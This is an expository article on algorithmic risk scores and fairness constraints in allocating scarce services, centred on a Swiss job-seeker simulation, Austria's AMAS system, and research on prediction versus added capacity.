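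Whether 12 points is a lot depends on what the study recorded. Early research on smoking found about nine times as many lung cancer deaths among smokers as among non-smokers, with a lower limit of about five, and no plausible unrecorded factor was strong enough to explain that. An early study of vitamin C also found a large effect. Cancer patients who took it lived about 160 days longer, with a lower limit of 100 days. But the researchers hadn't accounted for the stage of the disease, and randomised trials later found no benefit.

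Zhang and Small therefore suggest comparing the unrecorded factor with a recorded one. In the example with light and heavy cases, being a heavy case adds 16 points to a client's risk. Heavy cases make up 62.5% of the untrained clients with long gaps and none of the trained ones, so selection accounts for $0.625\times16=10$ of the 20 points of apparent effect. The career gap, which is recorded, adds 30 points to an untrained client's risk. If being a heavy case added as much, selection would account for nearly 19 of the 20 points.

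The centre can calculate how this uncertainty affects the whole forecast. The table below assumes that past caseworkers trained 20% of the men and 20% of the women with long gaps, that training helps all clients with long gaps equally, and that the new rules ignore whether a case is light or heavy. The effect on people without long gaps stays at five points.

| True effect of training on people with long gaps | Gender gap if they get all the places | Gender gap if they get all the places, in equal shares for each sex | All clients long-term unemployed under either rule |
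|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4.4 points | 6.0 points | 41.0% |
| 10 points | 4.8 points | 5.6 points | 42.0% |
| 5 points | 5.0 points | 5.4 points | 42.5% |
| No effect | 5.2 points | 5.2 points | 43.0% |

At present, the gender gap is 5.4 points and total unemployment is 42.5%. Reserving places for people with long gaps would narrow the gender gap in every row, but it would reduce total unemployment only if training lowers their risk by more than five points. In the bottom row, the gender gap narrows only because people without long gaps, more of whom are men, lose useful training. A centre that reported only the range for the gender gap would hide this.

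The effect of an unprecedented decision is much harder to forecast. Suppose the centre had trained only people without long gaps, so that its present gender gap was 6.4 points. It would have no data on trained people with long gaps, and their unemployment rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If that rate is the same for both sexes, giving all the places to people with long gaps would produce a gender gap of between 1.2 and 9.2 points. If we also assume that training does no harm, the upper limit falls to 6.0 points, so the gender gap would narrow, although total unemployment could still rise from 44% to 45%. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) describes the same pattern in the statistical literature, where bounds based on almost no assumptions are usually wide and assumptions about the direction of an effect can narrow them. The paper extends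 such methods to rules that give people only a chance of treatment, as a lottery or a caseworker with discretion does.

Other methods assume a limit on how much unrecorded factors could have influenced past decisions. In one, a number $\Gamma$ caps how much these factors could have changed a person's odds of treatment. $\Gamma=1$ means they had no influence, and larger values allow more. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) uses such limits to calculate a range for the difference in predictive performance between an old policy and a new one. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) instead limits how much average outcomes can differ between selected and unselected people with the same records, and recommends basing the limit on knowledge of the field. For a job centre, that might mean asking caseworkers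 how they chose among similar clients.

Retrospective fairness tests need such ranges too. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) applied sensitivity analysis to common retrospective tests on 14 standard datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could greatly change the results. They also examined combinations of biases, whose joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

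Considering doubts together matters for forecasts too. If training lowers the risk of people with long gaps by 10 points instead of 20, reserving places for them narrows the career-gap centre's gender gap to 4.8 points. If only half the caseworkers follow the rule, the gap narrows to 4.9. If both happen, it narrows to 5.1, an improvement of 0.3 points instead of the full point originally forecast.

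## What did a forecast find for job seekers in Switzerland?

Zezulka and Genin applied their formula to the records of people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They forecast how women and men would have fared if the employment service had used risk scores to decide who got priority for training. They considered two policies, one giving priority to people at the highest risk, as in Flanders, and the other to people in the middle of the risk range, as Austria planned to do.

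### The Flemish and Austrian systems

In Flanders, the employment service uses a model to estimate each client's chance of finding work within six months. It has removed sensitive attributes from the model because of privacy rules. The service has so far used the scores only to decide whom to contact first. A simulation that assigns training places in the same order therefore goes further than Flemish practice.

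Austria planned a more elaborate system, known as AMAS. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, lists ten inputs, including age group, gender, nationality group, education, health and care duties. AMAS did not use motivation, debt, addiction or housing. According to Zezulka and Genin, it put people in the top group if they had more than a 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. It put them in the bottom group if they had less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years. Everyone else was in the middle. About 120,000 of 340,000 unemployed people would have been in the bottom group, 170,000 in the middle and 50,000 in the top, according to 2017 figures reported by the party-linked news site Kontrast.at.

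PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the bottom group could still use 90–95% of support measures, but not expensive specialised training. Advisers could also overrule the system.

The Austrian employment service piloted AMAS from late 2018 and intended to make it compulsory from January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it, arguing that no law specifically allowed this use of personal data and that advisers might simply adopt the computer's result. A court sided with the service that December, the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that judgment three years later, and on 1 September 2025 the lower court again found for the service. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says the ruling supports the system's "continued use",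 but the system no longer exists. Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, says in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the ban forced it to delete everything in autumn 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros, and that it will not revive the project. Nobody will therefore be able to compare a forecast of the Austrian rule's effects with the results of using it nationwide.

### How the simulation worked

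The Swiss dataset covers 100,120 people aged 24 to 55. Zezulka and Genin kept only the German-speaking cantons, because caseworkers in other regions assigned programmes differently. Some people found a job before a caseworker could assign them to a programme. The records list them under "no programme", which makes having no programme look more effective than it is. To correct for this, the researchers gave everyone without a programme a hypothetical start date and dropped the 5,076 people who had found work before that date. They trained the models on half of the remaining 64,296 people and used the other 32,148 for the simulation.

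A person counts as long-term unemployed after 12 continuous months without work from the real or hypothetical start date. Overall, 41.4% of people became long-term unemployed. The rate was 43.6% for women and 39.7% for men, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

The first step was to estimate how each of six programmes would affect each person, using the doubly robust method. The averages differed widely:

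| First programme within six months | People in the simulation half | Average effect on the risk of long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23,785 | (baseline) |
| Job search | 5,868 | 3 points higher |
| Language course | 723 | 5 points lower |
| Personality training | 582 | 2 points lower |
| Computer course | 446 | 11 points lower |
| Vocational training | 423 | 11 points lower |
| Employment programme | 321 | 2 points higher |

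The largest programme appears to have done harm on average, while the two best had room for fewer than 3% of clients. These estimates assume unconfoundedness. That assumption is more plausible here than it would be for the Danish job centre whose caseworkers kept their judgements off the record, because Swiss caseworkers recorded how employable they thought each client was. The researchers also had data on the caseworkers themselves.

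The next step was to produce three sets of risk scores: one without a fairness constraint, one built to approach statistical parity between women and men, and one built to approach equal opportunity. All three left out the caseworkers' opinions, which an agency would not have at registration. With a cut-off of 50%, each set of scores was right about 64–65% of the time, compared with 59% for predicting that nobody would become long-term unemployed.

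The constraints were not strict, so the simulation tests scores that are fairer by the standards of parity and equal opportunity but don't fully meet them. The unconstrained score flagged a share of women 11.6 percentage points higher than the share of men. The parity version reduced this difference to 4.1 points, and the equal-opportunity version reduced it to 1.9. The equal-opportunity version also came closest to its own target of equal true positive rates, cutting the difference from 17.3 points to 4.4.

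The researchers then put everyone in a queue. The Flemish rule orders it from highest risk to lowest. Their version of the Austrian rule puts people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk first, also from highest to lowest, and everyone else after them in random order. The simulated service works down the queue until the programmes are full. It either gives each person the programme with the best estimated effect among those with places left, or draws a programme at random. The researchers intended these as the best and worst cases for how well caseworkers choose. They then repeated everything with two to five times as many places in every programme.

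### What the constraints did to the gender gap

With the Flemish queue and individually chosen programmes, the forecast rates of long-term unemployment were:

| Places | Risk score | Women | Men | Gender gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in 2003 | None | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points | 41.4% |
| Same number | Unconstrained | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points | 38.6% |
| Same number | Statistical parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 points | 38.6% |
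| Same number | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points | 38.6% |
| Five times as many | Unconstrained | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points | 34.6% |
| Five times as many | Statistical parity | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 points | 34.5% |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points | 34.5% |

(The gaps come from unrounded rates.)

Women have higher scores on average because they were more likely to stay unemployed. An unconstrained queue therefore puts more of them near the front, where the good courses still have places. A constraint makes women's scores more like men's, which understates women's risk and divides the places on good courses about equally between the sexes. Both sexes then improve by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same.

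In the paper's full tables, the gender gap is wider with either constraint than without one, for both queues and both ways of choosing programmes, at normal and at fivefold capacity. Women can still gain compared with the present. Under equal opportunity with the existing number of places, their rate falls by 2.7 points and men's by 2.9. In the terms that Liu and colleagues used for lending, the constraint causes women relative harm but not active harm.

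Zezulka and Genin's tables do not support their further conclusion that the constraints undermine efforts to lower overall long-term unemployment. With the existing number of places, the overall rate, rounded to a tenth of a point, is the same with and without a constraint for every combination of queue and programme choice. With five times as many places, the constraints lower the rate by a tenth of a point under one combination, raise it by a tenth under another, and make no difference under the other two.

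The constraints change who benefits. At fivefold capacity, equal opportunity leaves about 160 more of the roughly 14,000 women long-term unemployed than the unconstrained score does, and about 180 fewer of the 18,000 men. With the existing places, about 70 people of each sex are affected. The forecast is good evidence that the constraints work against closing the gender gap, though an official who cared only about the total number of long-term unemployed would have no reason to object to them.

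### Flemish or Austrian?

In the simulation, concentrating on the middle brought no advantage. These are the results with the unconstrained score:

| Queue and choice of programme | Overall rate, same places | Gender gap, same places | Overall rate, five times the places | Gender gap, five times the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish, chosen individually | 38.6% | 3.2 points | 34.6% | 0.9 points |
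| Austrian, chosen individually | 38.6% | 3.4 points | 34.6% | 1.2 points |
| Flemish, drawn at random | 40.0% | 3.6 points | 38.3% | 2.2 points |
| Austrian, drawn at random | 40.2% | 3.7 points | 38.3% | 2.4 points |

The equal overall rates are the more useful finding, because they count against Austria's argument that courses do little for people with very poor prospects. The Flemish queue's advantage on the gender gap is very small, about a tenth of a percentage point in each sex's unemployment rate with the existing places and individual choice.

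The simulated rule also differs from AMAS in ways that could matter. It uses one model where Austria had two, and it puts 40% of people in the middle group, compared with about half in the Austrian figures for 2017. AMAS would have barred its bottom group from certain courses, whereas the simulation only gives the people at highest risk the lowest priority. They may still get no place, because even at fivefold capacity the vocational, computer and language courses would have about 8,000 places for nearly 13,000 people in the middle group. So the simulation tests the idea of steering the best courses away from people at high risk, but it can't show how the Austrian system would have performed.

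The choice of programme made more difference than the choice of queue. Giving each person the programme with the best estimated effect, rather than a random one, lowered the overall rate by about 1.5 points with the existing places and by 3.7 points with five times as many. It also narrowed the gender gap under both queues. A real service would probably gain less, since few caseworkers choose programmes at random.

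### A larger gap, between citizens and foreigners

Gender was not the largest inequality in the Swiss records. Among non-citizens, 51.5% became long-term unemployed, compared with 35.7% of Swiss citizens. The Flemish queue with individually chosen programmes cut this gap of 15.8 points to 9.5 with the existing places and to 4.6 at fivefold capacity. (The paper's table for fivefold capacity has the headings for citizens and non-citizens the wrong way round.)

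Most of the benefit went to non-citizens. With the existing places, their rate fell by 6.9 points, while the rate for citizens fell by 0.6 points. When the service assigned programmes at random, citizens did slightly worse than in the 2003 records.

The gender constraints also affected the citizenship gap, although they were not designed to. With five times as many places, that gap under the Austrian queue was 5.3 points with the unconstrained score and about 6.5 points with either constrained score. An agency that tested only for fairness between women and men could have widened the larger citizenship gap without noticing. Gender and citizenship also interacted, with the gender gap among unmarried foreigners reversing under both queues when there were four or five times as many places.

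### How precise are these figures?

The paper reports no margins of error for its forecasts. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the individual estimates, and say that how to do so is an open problem. They give confidence intervals for the programmes' average effects, but these are implausibly narrow. Both ends of the interval for vocational training are 11.12 points. Only 858 people in the sample took vocational training, and 29% of them became long-term unemployed. With so few people, that 29% has a margin of error of about three points either way from chance alone, before any allowance for how caseworkers selected them.

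Differences between two simulated rules can be estimated more precisely than this, because the same errors affect both rules. But the paper doesn't show whether a difference of 0.2 points, such as that between the Flemish and Austrian gender gaps, would appear again in a new sample. The effect of about two points from the constraints at fivefold capacity is a safer finding.

The simulation probably overstates the gains from choosing a programme for each person individually. It uses the same estimates to choose the programme and to predict the result, so it tends to choose programmes whose benefits it has overestimated. Suppose two courses each cut everyone's risk by 10 points, but each estimate is randomly five points too high or five too low. Always choosing the course that looks better would appear to cut risk by 12.5 points on average.

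The comparison with 2003 needs particular caution. With the existing places, the Flemish queue and individual choice are forecast to keep about 900 people out of long-term unemployment. The two best programmes have only 869 places in total, and in 2003 those places were already helping the people who had them. Much of the forecast gain must therefore come from reassigning places in other programmes, especially the 5,868 job search places, or from errors in the model. The comparison also sets an observed 41.4% against a predicted 38.6%, so if the model is generally too optimistic, that error would look like an effect of the new rule.

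Fivefold capacity also makes it less plausible that treatment effects are stable. Vocational and computer courses would have places for more than 13% of clients, up from under 3%. If the courses displace other job seekers, as the French counselling did, the effect measured on the small programmes of 2003 would overstate the effect of the larger ones.

The age of the data makes the absolute numbers even harder to use. A computer course in 2003 may have taught skills that most job seekers now have, and the mix of jobs has changed. Switzerland's gender gap in long-term unemployment persisted long after 2003, so the question is still relevant there. But a Swiss official who wanted to introduce a risk score today would need to rerun the forecast on recent records.

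### Constraints the study did not try

Zezulka and Genin tested two fairness criteria but not multicalibration, which they call a notable omission. Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups, such as married women without Swiss citizenship, not only among women and men overall.

This omission limits how far the result generalises. The unconstrained score was already approximately calibrated for both sexes, so it passed one of the standard retrospective tests, and it produced the narrowest gender gaps. Requiring calibration by gender would have changed the score little. The study therefore shows that statistical parity and equal opportunity can work against equality of outcomes when an agency helps those at highest risk, but not that every retrospective criterion does.

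The simulation also leaves out that people refuse courses, drop out or ask for different ones, and Zezulka and Genin call their own approach "rather paternalistic" for this reason. It assigns everyone at once, whereas a job centre has to decide about people as they register, without knowing who will come in next month.

### Later work on the same records

In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), economists at the University of St. Gallen, apply a different definition of fairness to the 2003 dataset. They require that a person's chance of being sent to each programme not depend on gender or nationality. They chose these attributes partly because Swiss policy promotes equal opportunities regardless of gender or nationality, and partly because of criticism of the Austrian system. They aim for equal access to programmes, whereas Zezulka and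 Genin measured equality of outcomes afterwards.

Bearth and colleagues estimated how many of the next 31 months each person would work after each programme, instead of ranking people by risk. They then searched for the policy tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, that would produce the most months of work. The questions could cover age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree.

Leaving gender and nationality out of the questions still leaves access unequal, because men and women, and Swiss and foreign workers, differ in earnings and education. The researchers therefore replaced each answer with the person's rank within their own group. A question about low earnings then uses a different cutoff in francs for Swiss women than for Swiss men, so that the same share of each group falls below it. Where many people share an answer, as with having a degree, the tree may have to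 separate them at random.

The table gives the results for people whose records the researchers had set aside. The third column shows how strongly programme assignment is associated with gender and nationality, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Who or what assigns programmes | Average months in work | Association with gender and nationality | Sent to vocational training | Sent to a computer course |
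|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers in 2003 | 14.53 | 0.065 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Tree that uses gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 | 20.1% | 79.9% |
| Tree that leaves them out | 17.88 | 0.266 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| Tree that uses ranks within groups | 17.88 | 0.087 | 13.0% | 87.0% |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Bearth and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces employment only slightly in this setting. Under the fairest tree, the average person would lose less than one day of work in 31 months compared with the tree that uses gender and nationality. But the last row suggests that this is because the trees can send everyone on a computer course. Nobody then has to go without a good place, so there is hardly anything to divide unfairly. These trees would need about 37 times as many places on the two best programmes as Switzerland had. In the earlier simulation,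 the conflict between women and men arose because those places were scarce. The caseworkers' assignments were also slightly less associated with gender and nationality than those of the fairest tree, since most people in every group got no programme.

Even so, in both studies a fairness requirement barely changed the average result but changed who gained. Bearth and colleagues found that moving to the fairer tree helped some people and hurt others, mainly among those with a weaker attachment to the labour market. Both studies use data on the same people and assume unconfoundedness, so a flaw in the records could distort both results in the same way.

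Bearth and colleagues point out that equal access is not always a sensible aim. A course in the local language would waste a native speaker's time and could prolong their unemployment, so sending equal shares of Swiss and foreign clients would help nobody. For an agency that cares more about results than about equal access, they cite 2023 work by Körtner and Bach, also on Swiss data, that builds the decision-maker's aversion to inequality into the search for the best assignment.

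## Should an agency predict risk, predict who benefits, or offer more places?

The simulated Swiss service had both a risk score and estimates of its programmes' effects. An agency with only a risk score knows who is likely to do badly, but not whether its programmes would help them.

### What a risk score leaves out

Suppose an accurate model gives two clients at a job centre the same 60% risk of long-term unemployment. People like the first client have a 70% risk without training and a 40% risk with it. Their recorded risk is 60% because the centre has trained a third of them in the past. People like the second client have a 60% risk with or without training. The identical scores don't show that a training place would help the first client a lot but wouldn't help the second.

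The score is ambiguous because recorded outcomes depend partly on past decisions, as with the home loans earlier, so a model that predicts those outcomes also partly predicts what caseworkers will do. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), argue that a high score therefore means only that the client is at high risk if the agency proceeds as usual. Officials making decisions tend to read more into it. A dove takes it to mean that the client will fail unless someone helps, and a hawk that the client will fail whatever anyone does. An earlier paper, *Risk Scores in Algorithmic Decision-Making as Statistical Fatalism*, is named after the danger of the hawk's reading.

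### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

Low scores can mislead too. In a 1997 study from Pittsburgh, researchers tested methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home. A history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. This matched the records, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average pneumonia patient. A doctor who used these predictions to send low-risk patients home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

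Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% die if treated at home. The model correctly predicts a 5% risk. If doctors then send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, a quarter of the asthmatics die, so acting on the prediction makes it false. This can happen without any prejudice or historical injustice.

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If an agency refuses training to clients with high risk scores, more of those clients stay unemployed, and the scores look accurate. According to Zezulka and Genin, high-risk workers in the Swiss data were less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most. Part of their recorded risk may therefore have come from how the employment service had treated them.

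Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to detect than self-defeating ones. Doctors would notice that supposedly safe patients were dying, but a job centre that neglected its high-risk clients would see its forecasts confirmed, and might conclude that it could not have helped them. Neither kind of prediction is bad in itself, since an agency usually hopes that a high risk score will prompt help that prevents the predicted outcome.

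### Should a prediction aim to come true?

One response is to allow for the effect of the prediction and announce a figure that will still be correct after people have acted on it. Zezulka and Genin use the pneumonia case to show what is wrong with this. Suppose the share of asthmatics whom doctors admit rises steadily with the announced risk, from nobody at 0% to everybody at 20%. With the death rates above, the only announcement that comes true is 12.5%. Doctors then admit 62.5% of asthmatics, and the death rate is

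$$0.625\times5\%+0.375\times25\%=12.5\%$$

The forecast is perfect, but two and a half times as many asthmatics die as when doctors admitted them all.

Some philosophers of science recommend instead weighing the harm that a mistaken prediction would do. Zezulka and Genin reply that this example involves no mistaken prediction. It is also often unclear whether overestimating or underestimating risk would be worse. Overestimating women's risk of unemployment harms them if hawks run the job centre, because the women lose training, while underestimating it harms them if doves run it.

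Other researchers have proposed choosing predictions for their effects, even if the predictions are inaccurate. Zezulka and Genin imagine modellers who want to narrow Austria's gender gap in employment. Caseworkers in Vienna favour high-risk clients and those in Graz favour medium-risk ones, so the modellers label more women in Graz as medium-risk. The gap narrows at first, but then the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, suspect that someone is understating the risks, and start reserving places for low-risk clients, who are more often men. In a talk on the same argument, *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, Genin and Zezulka ask whether the modellers would have to anticipate this reaction as well, and doubt that such reactions are stable enough to predict.

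The Graz story is invented, so it shows how steering could fail but not how often it would. Their other objection applies even if the caseworkers never find out. Modellers who steer have already decided what a good result is, so officials who still disagree about that can't use the predictions to settle their disagreement.

### Telling officials what each option would do

Zezulka and Genin propose that modellers instead report their best estimates of both $Y^0$ and $Y^1$, the outcomes without and with help. A doctor who reads that an asthmatic has a 25% risk at home and a 5% risk in intensive care is unlikely to send the patient home. Zezulka and Genin say such estimates should let an official judge the options by her own values, and should also let everyone in a dispute judge them by the values of the others.

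In their example, a hawk called Harry and a dove called Doris disagree about whether to train a client called Wallace. The table adds two other clients and some invented risks of long-term unemployment. The centre has one place left.

| Client | Risk without training | Risk with training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| Wallace | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Bruno | 50% | 28% | 22 points |

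A program built for Doris would pick the neediest client, Agnes, while one built for Harry would pick the client who would gain most, Bruno. If Doris and Harry saw the full table, they might both settle on Wallace, who is almost as needy as Agnes and would gain almost as much as Bruno. They would have to agree on the estimates, but not on why he should get the place.

This works only if reporting the estimates leaves $Y^0$ and $Y^1$ unchanged. Zezulka and Genin think this condition is usually realistic when different people make the decision and provide the help. Otherwise, a doctor who hears that a patient will do well in hospital might take less care. The condition looks doubtful for the Swedish job seekers described earlier, whose treatment was meetings with caseworkers.

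The estimates are also harder to make than a risk score, because the agency never sees both of Wallace's outcomes. Even with unconfoundedness or an experiment, an estimate for one person is much less certain than an average over thousands of people. If Wallace's 20 points could easily be 5 or 35, Harry and Doris have less to agree on than the table suggests.

### The case for policy learning

Policy learning avoids some of this difficulty by looking directly for the best decision rule. Let $w$ be the benefit a person would get from a place, $\pi(X)$ the chance that the rule gives them one, and $\alpha$ the agency's capacity as a share of its clients. The agency then solves

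$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E[w\,\pi(X)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E[\pi(X)]\le\alpha$$

The trees that Bearth and colleagues fitted to the Swiss records are an example, with months of work as the benefit.

The main argument for this approach is that many errors in estimating gains don't change who gets a place. If a place goes to anyone who would gain at least 10 points, Bruno gets one whether his gain is estimated at 30 points or at its true value of 22. But estimating someone's gain at 9 points when it is really 11, a much smaller error, would deny that person a place. A method that concentrates on the decision can accept large harmless errors to avoid small harmful ones. Learning a good allocation can also take less data than estimating how effects differ between people, as Casacuberta and Hardt found in 2026. The approach also has an explicit goal, unlike steering.

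Zezulka and Genin accept that policy learning serves people who share the chosen goal, but they object that it gives everyone else only a list of names. Harry can't tell from Doris's list how much employment it would sacrifice, and Doris can't tell from Harry's how many needy people it would leave out. Zezulka and Genin add that neither could reliably forecast the results of the other's rule.

That last claim is too strong. An analyst can use the doubly robust estimates to forecast the average result of any rule, including a rival's, and Bearth and colleagues compared several rules on both employment and equality of access. An agency could do the same for hawks and doves before choosing between them. The complaint is more convincing about individual cases. Doris can't learn from averages whether Wallace narrowly missed the list or was nowhere near it, and a caseworker who receives only names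 has little information for judging an unusual case. Such cases will occur. In a contest to predict how children in a large American survey would fare, none of 160 modelling approaches was very accurate about outcomes such as school grades, and they all made errors on the same families.

Zezulka and Genin point to a method that combines the two approaches. Kim and Perdomo showed in 2023 how to use randomised trial data to build a predictor that finds the best rule for each of several agreed goals and forecasts how well each rule would meet the other goals. The participants must first agree on which rules are acceptable and write each goal as a formula, which may be the hardest part.

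### Highest risk or largest benefit?

With $Y=1$ for a bad outcome, an agency can rank people by their risk without help or by how much help would reduce it:

$$\mathbb E[Y^0\mid X]\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb E[Y^0-Y^1\mid X]$$

In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) want agencies to choose openly among these options instead of adopting whatever tool already exists. Many American homelessness services rank people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which assesses how likely they are to become homeless again within two years without more support. Ranking people by risk protects the most vulnerable, and risk is easier to estimate than benefit. But if housing is scarce, giving it to the people it would help most prevents more homelessness.

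Ranking people by risk can give a very different order from ranking them by how much they would benefit. Narayanan compares two students who may drop out of college. One is struggling, and the other plans to leave to run a start-up that already has investors. Their risk may be the same, but tutoring would help only the struggling student.

A risk score is sometimes enough to decide who gets help. A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because you already know what umbrellas do. Similarly, the course in the first section's invented job centre helped everyone equally, so ranking by risk didn't reduce total employment. Zezulka and Genin think that hawks and doves had no real conflict in Switzerland either, because training tended to help high-risk workers more. But they acknowledge that this won't always happen, and cite Sharma and Wilder's finding from randomised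 trials that benefits often don't rise steadily with risk. An agency that wants to please both sides therefore has to check how benefits vary with risk.

### Better predictions or more places?

The comparison so far has been between ways of sharing out a fixed number of places. An agency could also spend its money on more places. The job centre where some clients had long career gaps, used earlier to explain forecasting, shows how this changes the picture. It had training places for 20% of its clients. Applying the same formula to twice as many places, and to none, gives:

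| Policy | Women long-term unemployed | Men long-term unemployed | Gender gap | All clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 points | 45.0% |
| Places for 20%, by lottery | 45.2% | 39.8% | 5.4 points | 42.5% |
| Places for 20%, long gaps only | 43.2% | 38.8% | 4.4 points | 41.0% |
| Places for 40%, by lottery | 42.4% | 37.6% | 4.8 points | 40.0% |
| Places for 40%, long gaps only | 38.4% | 35.6% | 2.8 points | 37.0% |

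Doubling the places and drawing lots reduces total unemployment more than targeting the existing places does, but it narrows the gender gap less. A lottery would need places for 32% of clients to match the targeted rule on total unemployment, and for 53% to match it on the gender gap. So the value of targeting, measured in places, depends on what the agency is trying to achieve. (Displacement could make the extra places less effective than this.)

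Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out the general trade-off for an agency that wants the largest total benefit. His prediction-access ratio divides the gain from slightly more capacity by the gain from slightly better prediction. In his simplest model, benefits follow a bell curve and the predictor explains a share $\gamma^2$ of their variance. The ratio is then roughly

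$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}$$

To see why, let the benefits have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If places go to the people with the highest predicted benefits, the total benefit per client is

$$V=\alpha\mu+\gamma\sigma\,\phi(z)$$

where $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $\alpha$ of people above it, and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the curve there. One more place goes to the next person in line, whose predicted benefit is $\mu+\gamma\sigma z$. A small improvement in $\gamma$ is worth $\sigma\phi(z)$ per unit. When places are very scarce, $\phi(z)$ is close to $\alpha z$ and the average benefit $\mu$ matters little, so dividing one by the other gives about $\gamma/\alpha$. At less extreme levels of scarcity, a positive average benefit makes the ratio larger.

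Suppose a centre has 1,000 clients and 50 places on a course that adds two months of work on average, with a standard deviation of two months. Its model explains 20% of the variation in benefit. Ten more places would add about 34 months of work in total. Improving the model until it explained 30% would add only 21 months. The model would have to explain about 38% to match the gain from ten more places.

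Whether to buy the places still depends on their price. Perdomo's rule is to expand if the ratio is larger than the cost of extra capacity divided by the cost of better prediction. He limits the result to goods that help most people who get them, so it may not apply to Switzerland's job search programme, which appeared to do harm on average.

An agency may care more about finding the people who are worst off than about the total benefit. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, measure success by the share of the worst-off that the agency reaches. By their formula, an agency that can see 20% of the population, with a predictor that explains 25% of the variance in welfare, reaches 44% of the worst-off fifth. With the same predictor, it would reach 69% if it could see 40% of the population. If it could still see only 20% but the predictor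 explained 45% of the variance, it would reach 54%.

They call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because small improvements in it are most valuable when the model explains almost none of the variance, or when it explains almost all of it and capacity exactly matches the number of people in need. Between those extremes, where most existing systems operate, extra capacity usually gains more. This fits the job centre above, where a single recorded fact, the career gap, made targeting worthwhile. But a percentage point of capacity and a percentage point of explained variance are different things, so comparing them means little without knowing what each costs. The measure also counts people the agency reaches, whether or not it then helps them.

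### How the goal changes the answer

In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) replaced the bell curves with real data. In one example, they used a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that gives poor households \$100 a year. The programme identifies poor households by surveying them, which costs about \$13 per household surveyed. The researchers started from a typical programme, with survey data on 20% of households and enough money to pay 5%.

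If the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, the programme already had the right balance between surveys and payments. A second analysis changed only the definition of success. It used a measure common in development economics, under which money is worth more to poorer people. At the chosen setting, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household with half the income. By this measure, the programme should have spent more on surveys and paid fewer households, because finding the very poorest mattered more.

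Their other example uses German employment records. Information about job seekers' past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the gain from prediction, and four other groups of data added little. A simple rule based on past unemployment might therefore do almost as well as an elaborate model. They had no real figures for the cost of collecting each kind of data, so they couldn't say how much the agency should spend on data collection.

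An agency may not need to predict for individuals at all. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Shirali and colleagues that targeting individuals beats targeting whole groups, such as schools or neighbourhoods, only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is large. If need is concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, choosing those neighbourhoods is enough to reach most of the people in need. This too depends on the setting. A study of eviction prevention found that targeting individuals did substantially better than targeting neighbourhoods.

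### Sharper rankings under scarcity

Greater accuracy can also change how places are shared between groups. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, consider two groups whose average risks differ by $\Delta$. If the agency helps only people with scores above a high cut-off $t$, and $\rho$ measures how faithfully scores track risk, the ratio between the groups' chances of selection grows approximately as

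$$D\propto e^{t\rho\Delta}$$

In one simulation with places for 5% of people, using an accurate score meant selecting 7.4% of the higher-risk group and 2.6% of the lower-risk group. With scores half as accurate, the same model gives 6.3% and 3.7%, because chance determines more of the selections. Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies could group similar scores into bands and draw lots within each band, or provide more places.

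The term "trap" suggests that a larger ratio is worse, but the researchers accept that it can favour either group. In their test with American breast cancer records, selecting the 5% of patients at highest risk would give priority to 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients. Black patients were more likely to die, so if priority meant faster treatment, many people would want this difference. The researchers made existing scores less accurate by adding random noise, but did not test a more accurate model. To find out whether a more accurate ranking would be fairer, they would have to forecast how many people in each group would die, as well as how many would get places.

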